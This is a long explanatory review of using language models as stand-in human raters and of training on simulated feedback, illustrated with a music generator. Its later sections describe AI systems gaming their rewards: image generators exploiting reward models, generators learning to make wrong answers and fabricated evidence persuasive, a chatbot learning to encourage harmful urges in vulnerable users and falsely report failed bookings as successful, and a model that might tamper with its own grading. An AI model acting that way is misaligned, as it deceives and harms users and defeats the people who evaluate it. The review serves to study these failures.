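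Even a comparison with the 25% expected from guessing overstates how well the simulations did. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked the personalised model first about a third of the time. Always picking that model would have been right as often as the simulation that held its own conversations.

The order in which GPT-4o saw the models was part of the problem. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models each time, so a rater with no order bias would rank the model in each position first 25% of the time.

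| Rater | Ranked the first position best | Ranked the last position best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the real transcripts | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

The shuffling also helps explain how the group result could be so good. Each model appeared first about equally often, so the bias toward first place mostly cancelled out over 1,855 comparisons, but it remains in any single verdict. Moving each model through all four positions would reduce it, though that would take four times as many judgments.

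Kirk and colleagues caution that their method, giving GPT-4o a short description, is widely used but relatively naive, and doesn't show the best that simulation can achieve. Park and colleagues' study shows that adding information from interviews can make simulations more accurate. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original version of that study found that simulations built from interviews were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. Simulations built from demographic details reached about 70%. Both percentages are relative to people's own consistency, and are not the share of answers that the simulations got right.

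They also make weak simulations look strong. In the newer version of the study, people repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks. Always giving the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of their answers, which is 75% of people's own consistency. The last column below instead shows how much of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency each simulation closed.

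| Simulation | Matched the person | Most common answer | Self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X, own conversations | 32.3% | about 33% | 68.8% | none |
| PRISM-X, real transcripts | 40.1% | about 33% | 68.8% | about 20% |
| Survey, from demographic details | 60.4% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 5% |
| Survey, from an interview | 69.4% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 50% |
| Survey, from an interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 67% |
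| Survey, after training on other people's answers | 75.2% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 79% |

The interview made the simulations more accurate and more specific to each person. When Claude had only demographic details, its answers matched the actual person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. When Claude had the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the uninformed simulation's 64% of the time. Much of the benefit remained when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random, which lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%.

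The model in the last row had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting. A music developer would not have this advantage with a newly generated tune, because nobody has answered any questions about it yet.

Examples of a person's own ratings can also help a model predict how that person will rate. Furuhashi and colleagues found that, without such examples, many models' predictions had rank correlations of only about 0.1 with individual students' ratings. With six of the student's earlier evaluations in the prompt, the best model reached 0.48. It is hard to tell how good that is, because the students didn't rate the same feedback twice, which would have shown how consistent their own ratings were.

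### Why single verdicts look harder than averages

Agreement between simulated raters and people can differ widely even on the same data. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people got help from an AI assistant with mathematics or with writing a document, then rated the assistant out of 10. GPT-4o played these users and talked to the same assistants, and a language model rated the conversations. The rank correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for documents. Naous and colleagues tested their trained simulators on the same collection and found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for untrained simulators of the same size.

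The main reason is probably averaging. Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations for each task into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, and compared the group averages, while Naous and colleagues compared individual conversations. Averaging about 17 conversations per group can make a large difference.

The same simulated rater can look poor when tested against single ratings and excellent when tested against averages. Suppose the assistant's real quality accounts for 10% of the variance in people's ratings, and the other 90% comes from the particular person and conversation. A simulated rater that measured quality perfectly but had no information about the person would have a correlation of √0.1, or 0.32, with single ratings. Averaging 17 ratings divides the variance from the person and conversation by 17, from 0.9 to about 0.05, so the rater's correlation with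 the averages would be √(0.1/0.153), or 0.81.

Ratings in SimulatorArena varied widely from person to person. Among pairs of people who used an assistant to write about the same topic, 78.5% gave it different ratings, and 41.9% gave ratings more than one point apart.

The simulators in the two studies also had different information. Dou and colleagues built each user's profile, including preferences and writing habits, from that user's real conversation. Without the profiles, their correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. A developer who wants to simulate a user's reaction before the user has said anything won't have such a profile. Naous and colleagues' simulators read the real conversation and rated each reply as it came, so they didn't have to predict what the user would say.

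PRISM-X shows that the task is much harder when the simulator has to hold the conversations as well as judge them. GPT-4o then ranked different replies from the ones the participant had seen, and giving it the participant's real opening message made little difference. The 68.8% benchmark is too strict for this version because it compares a person's two verdicts on the same conversations. Someone who talked to the four models again the next day might well choose a different favourite.

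### Predicting behaviour

GPT-4o tended to pick work–life balance, remote work and universal basic income when it could choose the subject. Real participants also raised abortion, immigration to Britain, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent events outside GPT-4o's knowledge. Simulated participants resembled one another far more than real ones did, especially when the theme was emotional wellbeing.

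The simulated users were also much too agreeable. When a language model scored users' messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy towards the assistant, real people averaged 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. For natural, informal writing, real people averaged 7.3 and simulated users 2.3. The simulated users often repeated their own profiles unnecessarily.

This changed how the four models behaved. Flattery built up with real people, where a message one point more sycophantic led to a reply about 0.15 points more sycophantic. With simulated users, the same increase was followed by a reply about 0.08 points less sycophantic. The models still flattered simulated users more overall. A developer who used these simulations to test for flattery would therefore misjudge both how common it was and how it developed.

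Training on real conversations didn't reliably make Naous and colleagues' simulators complain at the same points as real users. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, training raised the smallest simulator's score from 57 to 69 but lowered the largest one's from 72 to 70.

Behaviour was also hard to predict when Park and colleagues gave the simulations long interviews with the people being simulated. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players acted too much like people trying to maximise their earnings. Interviews may not reveal how people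 act when generosity costs them money.

### Pictures, music and fiction

None of these studies tested how closely simulated raters matched the particular people they represented when judging pictures, music or fiction. Dou and colleagues' document task included creative writing, but mixed it with emails and blog posts. The nearest thing to a test of artistic taste is SimBench's set of joke ratings. Even the best models predicted these very badly, often doing worse than if they had assumed every rating was equally common. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to represent unusual or objectionable views. That could explain the poor predictions for offensive jokes, but it is less convincing for harmless ones.

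Taste in tunes may well be harder to predict than survey answers, because few facts about a person's life imply that they will dislike a syncopated jig. Models may also give high ratings for qualities that people value less. On the three-point scale that the Japanese students used, GPT-5's ratings differed from theirs by at least one point in 65 cases, and GPT-5's rating was higher in all of them. Nearly half of these cases involved the most comprehensive style of feedback. A similar bias toward thoroughness might lead a model to overrate a heavily ornamented tune.

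A proper test wouldn't be expensive. Thirty musicians could each describe the tunes they play and the ones they have given up, then judge a hundred pairs of new tunes, and judge the same pairs again two weeks later. At 45 seconds a pair, each session would take 75 minutes. Comparing the two sessions would show how consistent the musicians are with themselves, and their combined choices would show how well a developer could do by always predicting the majority's favourite.

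### When the group average is enough

Suppose that 60 of 100 listeners prefer a steady tune and 40 prefer a syncopated one. A simulation reproduces these totals exactly but assigns the preferences to listeners at random. If the developer wants one tune for everybody, the simulation still correctly identifies the steady tune as the one most listeners prefer.

The same simulation does harm if an app uses it to pick a tune for each listener. Of the 60 people who like the steady tune, 36 would get it, and of the 40 who like the syncopated one, 16 would get it. Only 52 people would be happy, compared with 60 if the app played everyone the steady tune. To be worth using here, a simulation must be right about more than 60% of individuals. GPT-4o failed the equivalent test in PRISM-X when it held its own conversations.

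Training one generator for a broad audience is closer to choosing one tune for everybody, so simulated raters' mistakes about individuals can be tolerable if they are random. Suppose 60% of real listeners prefer a plain version of a tune to an ornamented one, and each simulated listener answers at random half the time. The plain version's expected share falls to 55%, but a majority of a thousand simulated listeners would almost certainly still choose it.

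Mistakes that all the simulated listeners share are more dangerous. If the underlying model's bias toward ornament makes every simulated listener 15 percentage points less likely to choose the plain version, its share falls from 60% to 45%, and the ornamented version wins. Adding more personas only makes the wrong answer look more certain, because the same model plays all of them. Asking 200 real listeners would expose the error, since the margin of error would be only about 7 points either way. They would need to judge the generator's current tunes, because a simulation that can rank four quite different systems may still fail to distinguish two similar tunes.

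## Training on simulated feedback

A developer can replace human verdicts with simulated ones and leave the rest of the training procedure almost unchanged. For tunes, the loop works like this:

1. The generator writes two continuations of the same opening bars.
2. A language model reads both, along with a description of the listener if there is one, and gives a probability that each is the better one, averaged over both orders.
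3. A reward model learns to predict these probabilities.
4. The generator trains against the reward model, with a KL penalty.
5. The new generator writes fresh pairs, and the cycle repeats.

Many developers collect feedback and train the reward model only once, so the reward model becomes outdated as the generator changes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a version without a reward model, in which a language model rates each new output from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a 60% probability of a 7 and a 40% probability of an 8 give a score of 7.4. This removes the half-hour wait for human raters. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback started as a replacement for human comparisons and has since spread to evaluation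 and rubric-based rewards.

### A simulated crowd

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulated raters so that researchers could test training methods before paying for human judgements. A thousand comparisons cost $6 with simulated raters and about $300 with crowdworkers.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But the prompt gave a misleading picture of training. When the researchers trained on real crowdworkers' choices, people's opinion of the outputs improved for a while and then got worse as training continued. When they trained and tested with the GPT-4 prompt, there was no such decline. A researcher who relied on the prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer than it can.

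Dubois and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent. People disagree with each other and with themselves, which makes the reward model less accurate and gives the generator more errors to exploit. So they created 13 simulated annotators from different language models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the verdicts at random. The decline then appeared. It was strongest with both changes, but random reversals alone also seemed to produce it. Reversing a quarter of the verdicts turns a probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p, so an output that was always chosen is now chosen 75% of the time. The favourite output stays the same, but 65% agreement with people falls to 57.5%.

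Real people did judge some of the results. Crowdworkers compared the trained models' outputs with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

| Source of the training choices | Method | People preferred it to Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Reinforcement learning | 55% |
| Crowdworkers | Best of 16 | 51% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | Reinforcement learning | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | – | 44% |
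| 13 simulated annotators, with reversals | Reinforcement learning | 43% |

The simulated crowd that best matched training on human feedback produced a model that people liked no more than the one it started from. This is expected, because the added noise is meant to make learning harder. The noise is useful to a researcher rehearsing an experiment, but it hurts a developer who wants to release the trained model. Training with the single prompt gave about half the improvement that human choices gave. Some of the improvement was probably due to length, since crowdworkers and simulated annotators both preferred longer outputs and training made the outputs longer.

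The simulated raters worked well as a trial run for human feedback. Their ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from real people, or 0.94 excluding ready-made models such as GPT-4.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues, at Google, tested replacing human raters with a language model. They trained one generator on human choices between outputs and another on the language model's choices, then asked people to judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the human-trained version to the starting model 73% of the time and the AI-trained version 71% of the time. On helpful replies, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two trained versions with each other, they showed no overall preference. On a third task, people judged 88% of the AI-trained version's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-trained version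 and 64% for the starting model.

The researchers estimated that the labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and the labels didn't have to be very accurate. The largest labeller agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs and the smallest on only 62.7%. Yet people preferred the generator trained on the smallest labeller's choices to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the one trained on the largest labeller's choices, and the difference could be due to chance. DeepMind's music reward model also helped, although it was right only 60% of the time.

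Lee and colleagues compare the labeller's 78% favourably with the 73% to 77% agreement between people on the same collection. The comparison is biased in the labeller's favour, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater was confident.

When the smallest labeller scored outputs directly, without a reward model, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over summaries from the version that used a reward model. For helpful replies, the labeller was the same model that training started from, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time. This may be because a model can recognise a better reply more reliably than it can write one.

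This is good evidence for summaries and chatbot replies, where most people want roughly the same things, but weaker evidence for art. Lee and colleagues also tried a dataset built from Reddit votes, and after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement. They had asked the labeller which output was better without specifying for whom.

### Training for simulated people

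*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained a chatbot on conversations with 128 simulated people, each with a personality, a situation and one of 32 hidden preferences. One is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the chatbot offers advice. The chatbot is given a description of her and her messages, but it has to infer her preference from how she reacts.

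Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the full personas from short profiles, played the user for up to eight rounds, and scored each conversation from 0 to 1. The usual training method subtracts the average score for conversations with the same opening from each score, then divides by the spread of those scores. With only a few conversations per opening, the spread is unreliable, and scores of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 train the chatbot as strongly as 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. Wang and colleagues instead measured the spread across all personas with the same hidden preference. With 100 new personas, 64% of conversations scored above 0.70 under their method, compared with 55% under the usual one.

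The paper acknowledges that no person judged these conversations. Claude's scoring prompt included the student's hidden preference, so it didn't have to guess what she wanted. It is still untested whether real people in her situation want what her description specifies, and whether they would show it as the simulated student does. Simulated users in PRISM-X were far more agreeable than real ones, and a chatbot might also learn to raise its score by deceiving simulated users.

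In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used simulated readers to train a generator that rewrites explanations of fact-checks. The generator is meant to keep the facts the same but adapt the length, emphasis and wording to the reader, whose profile gives details such as age, education, news habits and thinking style. Qwen3.8-27B simulated the reader and chose between explanations in four styles.

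A reader may choose an explanation only because it is well written, and the generator can't learn that reader's taste from such a choice. So Wen and colleagues looked for one reader who preferred explanation A to B and another who preferred B to A. Since neither explanation is preferred overall, the generator can fit both choices only by using the readers' profiles.

The reader's choices also depended on the order of the explanations. In a small check, when the explanations were reshuffled, the reader repeated a choice it had made once only 59% of the time. The researchers therefore showed the four explanations in four orders and kept a choice only if the reader made it in at least three of them. This discarded 23% of cases, and the reader repeated 71% of the remaining choices after another reshuffle.

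Three language models, each playing the target reader, preferred the rewrites to the original explanations in 85% to 95% of cases. The margin over other systems' rewrites depended on the judge. Qwen, whose choices were used to train the generator, preferred the trained generator's version to Claude Sonnet 5's in 77% of the cases where its choice didn't change with the order in which the two were shown. GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no part in the training, preferred it in 54% of such cases, and was less favourable to the generator than Qwen was against all eight rival systems. Part of the gain may therefore come from fitting Qwen's particular preferences, though GLM could also be a noisier judge.

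No human readers took part here either, and Wen and colleagues leave testing with them to future work. Using several language models as judges protects against the quirks of one but not against assumptions they share. One simulated reader was a man with a postgraduate degree who, according to his profile, relied on intuition and seldom deliberated. He got two short sentences on why plants can't absorb all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, while more deliberate readers got whole paragraphs. A language model given the same profile would probably approve of the short answer, but a real man like him might want to know more.

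### Asking when the model is uncertain

A developer can have a model judge most outputs and people judge the rest. Lee and colleagues simply combined human and AI labels and saw no improvement over human labels alone, so it may matter which outputs people judge.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs of responses to have judged. They added 100 small networks to the model, which start from different random numbers and learn from the same choices. The networks' predictions tend to converge on pairs like those already judged but can still differ on other pairs. For each prompt, the generator writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs, and the procedure selects the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most.

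A pair can be a close call even when the networks' predictions don't differ. Suppose every network gives tune A a 50% chance of beating tune B. The variance is zero, and another answer would teach the model little, because every network already predicts that listeners are split. If instead half the networks give tune C a 90% chance of beating tune D and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a single answer is strong evidence against one half of the networks.

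With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary training on 200,000. The paper also projects a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but it does so by extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 choices in the experiments. Besides choosing questions differently, the new method updated both the generator and the reward model after every 64 choices, while ordinary training collected all its choices on the starting model's responses.

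A reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices, answered the questions in place of a human. The same model, rather than real people, also judged the final results. The learner assumes that a rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which is true of this model but not of real raters. The pairs on which the networks disagree most could also be strange ones about which people have no settled preference. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a similar rule for choosing pairs sometimes did worse than choosing them at random.

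### Acting on the predicted verdict

Paul Christiano has also proposed counterfactual oversight, a scheme that consults people at random. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for it. As Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes it, the system flips a biased coin whenever it needs a verdict. The coin comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 times, and the system then sends the item to a person, who can answer much later. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the system predicts what the person would say if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction immediately.

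Suppose a tune generator needs a million verdicts and the coin comes up heads once in a thousand flips, so people judge about a thousand tunes. They could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 167 hours, whereas a million quick judgements would take 5,600. The predictions would then be of considered verdicts instead of first impressions, so they would be closer to what a listener would endorse on reflection.

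The case for the scheme goes roughly like this:

1. A model can learn to predict a person's verdicts from a few examples, together with what it knows about people in general.
2. The model can't tell in advance which items the person will check.
3. So its accuracy on the checked items is a fair guide to its accuracy on the rest.
4. Its predictions don't influence the person's verdicts.
5. The person's considered verdict is the right one to act on.
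6. So acting on the predictions is nearly as good as asking every time, and far cheaper.

Random checks keep the model's predictions reliable. If people only checked short tunes, the model could be accurate on those and very inaccurate on long ones without anyone finding out. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that random checking is close to the ordinary precaution of continuing to label a random sample, and to train on it, after releasing a system. He thinks that using a truly unpredictable coin to decide what to check would be overkill in most cases.

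A random sample can still miss rare failures. If the predictions are badly wrong for one tune in 10,000, a thousand random checks have only about a 10% chance of including such a tune. Missing such a failure hardly matters for folk tunes, but it would matter for a system that operates heavy machinery, one of Christiano's examples.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that restates the idea, lists several open problems with it. One is that a model that keeps learning will eventually adjust to new kinds of item, but may perform very badly in the meantime. A generator in training constantly produces new kinds of tune, so its simulated rater would always be adjusting.

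Keeping the person's verdict independent is also hard, even if developers hide each prediction until the person has answered. A commenter on the post imagines several groups each hiding their own predictions while everybody can see the others'. If several music apps published charts of predicted hits, for example, each would learn from listeners whom the other charts had influenced, as in Music Lab. Training may also produce a model with some aim other than accurate prediction, which is known as the inner alignment problem. According to the discussion below the post, a model that tries to predict well and one that would tamper with its own grading behave identically until tampering becomes possible.

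Christiano accepts that a weak predictor will make mistakes a person would have caught, but claims that the system won't fail because its preferences differ from the person's. I doubt this distinction holds for matters of taste. A simulated listener that overrates ornament by the same amount every time will train a generator just as a real listener who loves ornament would.

Christiano also concedes that even perfect predictions would reproduce the person's mistakes. Giving the person more time for each judgment should reduce careless errors, but it won't help if their preferences are flawed even after careful thought.

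### Correcting simulated verdicts with an audit

Random checks can also correct a simulated average. The developer has people judge a random sample of the items, works out how far the simulated verdicts were off on that sample, and applies the same correction to the whole set:

estimate = average simulated verdict on all items + average of (human verdict − simulated verdict) on the audited items

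Suppose simulated listeners approve of 70% of a generator's tunes. People approve of 58% of the audited tunes, and the simulated listeners approve of 69% of them. The average gap is 0.58 − 0.69 = −0.11, so the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59. This is slightly higher than people's 0.58 because the simulated listeners approve of slightly fewer of the audited tunes (69%) than of all the tunes (70%).

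Statisticians call this a difference estimator. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a possibly biased substitute for human labels and mentions work on combining many AI labels with a few human ones.

On average, the correction removes the bias however poor the simulation is. But the corrected estimate is more precise than people's verdicts alone only if the simulation is fairly accurate about individual tunes. Suppose people audit 200 tunes out of many thousands. Their approval rate on its own has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the simulated and human verdicts differ on 15% of tunes, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5 points. If they differ on 40%, the margin is about 9 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulation. With these approval rates, the two estimates are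 equally precise when the verdicts differ on about 26% of tunes.

The sample also has to be random. Tunes picked because the reward model was uncertain about them are useful for training it, but the gap on those tunes may be much larger or smaller than the gap elsewhere. A developer who wants to both train the reward model and measure the gap can reserve some of the human judgements for randomly chosen tunes.

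Subtracting 0.11 from every tune's score would not affect training, which depends only on the differences between scores. The overall correction is useful for other decisions, such as whether a generator is good enough to release. To improve the training signal, the developer has to measure the gap separately for different kinds of tune.

Suppose half the tunes are ornamented and half plain, and simulated approval is 75% for the ornamented tunes and 65% for the plain ones. In the audit, the gap is −0.20 for ornamented tunes and −0.02 for plain ones. The corrected figures are 55% and 63%, so the order reverses, although the overall average is still 59%. The developer needs enough human verdicts on each kind of tune and has to know which kinds to separate. If the simulated listeners overrate a feature nobody thought to measure, such as a particular closing phrase, the correction will leave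 that error in the training signal.

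## What hard training does to a stand-in

Suppose a developer trains a tune generator on the predicted verdicts of one dance teacher. The simulated teacher gives high marks to any tune with a strong opening, so the generator writes more of them. This could turn out badly in three ways:

- The stand-in mispredicts the person. The real teacher dislikes these tunes.
- The person misjudges the work. The teacher hears twenty seconds and approves, then finds out in class that nobody can dance to the second half.
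- The system changes the person's judgement. After a year of the generator's tunes, the teacher expects a strong opening and marks down good tunes that start quietly.

Suppose the developer has a perfect simulation of the teacher, which gives any tune the verdict she would give it at any time. The teacher would approve the undanceable tune after twenty seconds, so the simulation approves it too. It also correctly predicts that a year of strong openings would change her marks, so a generator rewarded over the whole year could raise its score by causing that change. A perfect simulation might even make matters worse, because the teacher can hear only a few hundred tunes a week, while the generator can try millions on the simulation until it finds the kind she would wrongly approve.

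People often learn to like music they once found difficult, so a change of taste isn't always a failure. The teacher's change is suspect because training reinforced it for raising the score, whether or not she would have wanted it.

### How far a score can rise before quality falls

Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the stand-in's score while real people's ratings of the output stop improving or get worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

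Tracking overoptimisation with real people is expensive because it takes many accurate judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a generator against each small model, and recorded both scores. The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell.

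Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original, and let R be the gain in gold score. The results fitted two formulas:

best of n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

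The gain is largest where the slope of R is zero. For best of n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times that distance. Beyond the peak, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best of n and at about 2.72 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

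One example is best of n with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the distance is known for each n.

| Tunes written for each one kept | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 17 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,800 | 2.63 | 0.90 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Picking the best of 22,000 tunes works about as well as picking the best of 6, although the small reward model would score the pick from 22,000 much higher. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the distance d is 2.72 and falls to zero at d = 7.39. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same improvement.

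Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose a tune's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A tune that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but choosing tunes with higher scores still gives better tunes on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The decline was smaller with larger reward models.

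One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Its top choice among 100 was about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Its top choice among 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The smooth curves therefore describe averages over many questions, not any single one.

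Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. A correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. That study measured quality by GPT-4's choices, so in both studies a model stood in for human raters. The best evidence that the same thing happens with people is the AlpacaFarm experiment, in which crowdworkers' opinion of the outputs also rose and then fell.

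### Pictures that score better and look worse

The decline is easy to see in pictures. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a picture generator to score highly on the reward model HPS v2. The score kept rising while the colours became garish. When they used a different reward model, the pictures turned unnaturally dark.

Wang and colleagues blame the damage on dividing scores by their spread, which turns tiny differences into strong signals. *PB-GRPO* also tried to correct this step. Wang and colleagues instead have a model compare every pair of pictures, and they reward each picture by the share of comparisons it wins. They report that this greatly reduces the damage and makes pictures fit their prompts better.

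The remedy may work, but the explanation is doubtful. If three pictures score 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the comparing model puts the pictures in the same order, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, which the method rescales in the same way to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Any benefit here must come from a more accurate ordering. A comparing model with a consistent bias towards dark pictures would still train the generator to make them.

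Newer work has found similar failures with other rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such failures arise because each reward captures only one aspect of a picture, such as its beauty or its fit to the prompt. In *GDRO* (2026), the reward came from software that reads lettering in pictures. The generator got the maximum reward by making the lettering dominate the picture, which lost most of its other detail. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes a method designed to prevent such failures, but human evaluations still showed that training against PickScore tended to lower image quality.

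### When people approve of convincing errors

Gao and colleagues treat the gold score as the truth, so their formulas don't cover cases where people's judgments are wrong. One example they mention is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors more convincing. In one task, a generator chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could count how often people approved of wrong ones.

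They used three stand-ins for human approval. The first was a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the second was a reward model trained on chatbot users' choices between replies. The third, used for programs, was a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Real people then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

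| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, chatbot users' choices | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the generator's outputs more correct, but it made the fabricated evidence more believable and the arguments for wrong answers more consistent. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

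Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut the stories to a fraction of their length. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the generator usually had to guess. The reward models didn't receive the story at all, so the reward could depend only on how plausible the argument sounded. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

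Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used chatbot users' choices. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer generator and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer generator but limited the information again, it learned to do little better than guess. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. The original study's first author told them that the limited information was part of the design, although the paper doesn't mention it.

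This is a strong objection to the claim that standard training makes chatbots misleading. The human result still holds, though. People approved more errors from a generator that had been rewarded for sounding right when it had little chance of getting the answer correct. Wen and colleagues also found that rewarding correctness directly produced a generator that misled people far less often.

The flawed setup may be more realistic for music and fiction. A reward model given only the first ten seconds of a tune is in much the same position as one that is never given the story. It can reward a promising start, but it can't measure whether the rest of the tune fulfills that promise.

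*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After chatbots were trained on human feedback, more than 80% of their replies got the top satisfaction rating, but vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more common in a simulated marketplace.

### Training a chatbot to work on its users

A chatbot can also raise its ratings by influencing the people who give them, or by identifying those who are easy to please in harmful ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with new conversations.

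There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rated replies highly if they encouraged it.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it, they had a good experience and gave later replies higher ratings.
- In booking, the chatbot's attempt to book a ticket failed, but users couldn't see the failure.
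- In political questions, users rewarded agreement with their views.

The chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged users' urges, left out the dangers of what they were considering, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The advice conversations are the clearest case of changing a person's judgement, because the chatbot raised its later ratings by influencing what users did. The false booking claims worked because users lacked information, so they count as convincing errors.

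Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in the vulnerable 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't state that the users were gullible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that users noticed within days, but a fault that affects one user in fifty could easily go unnoticed.

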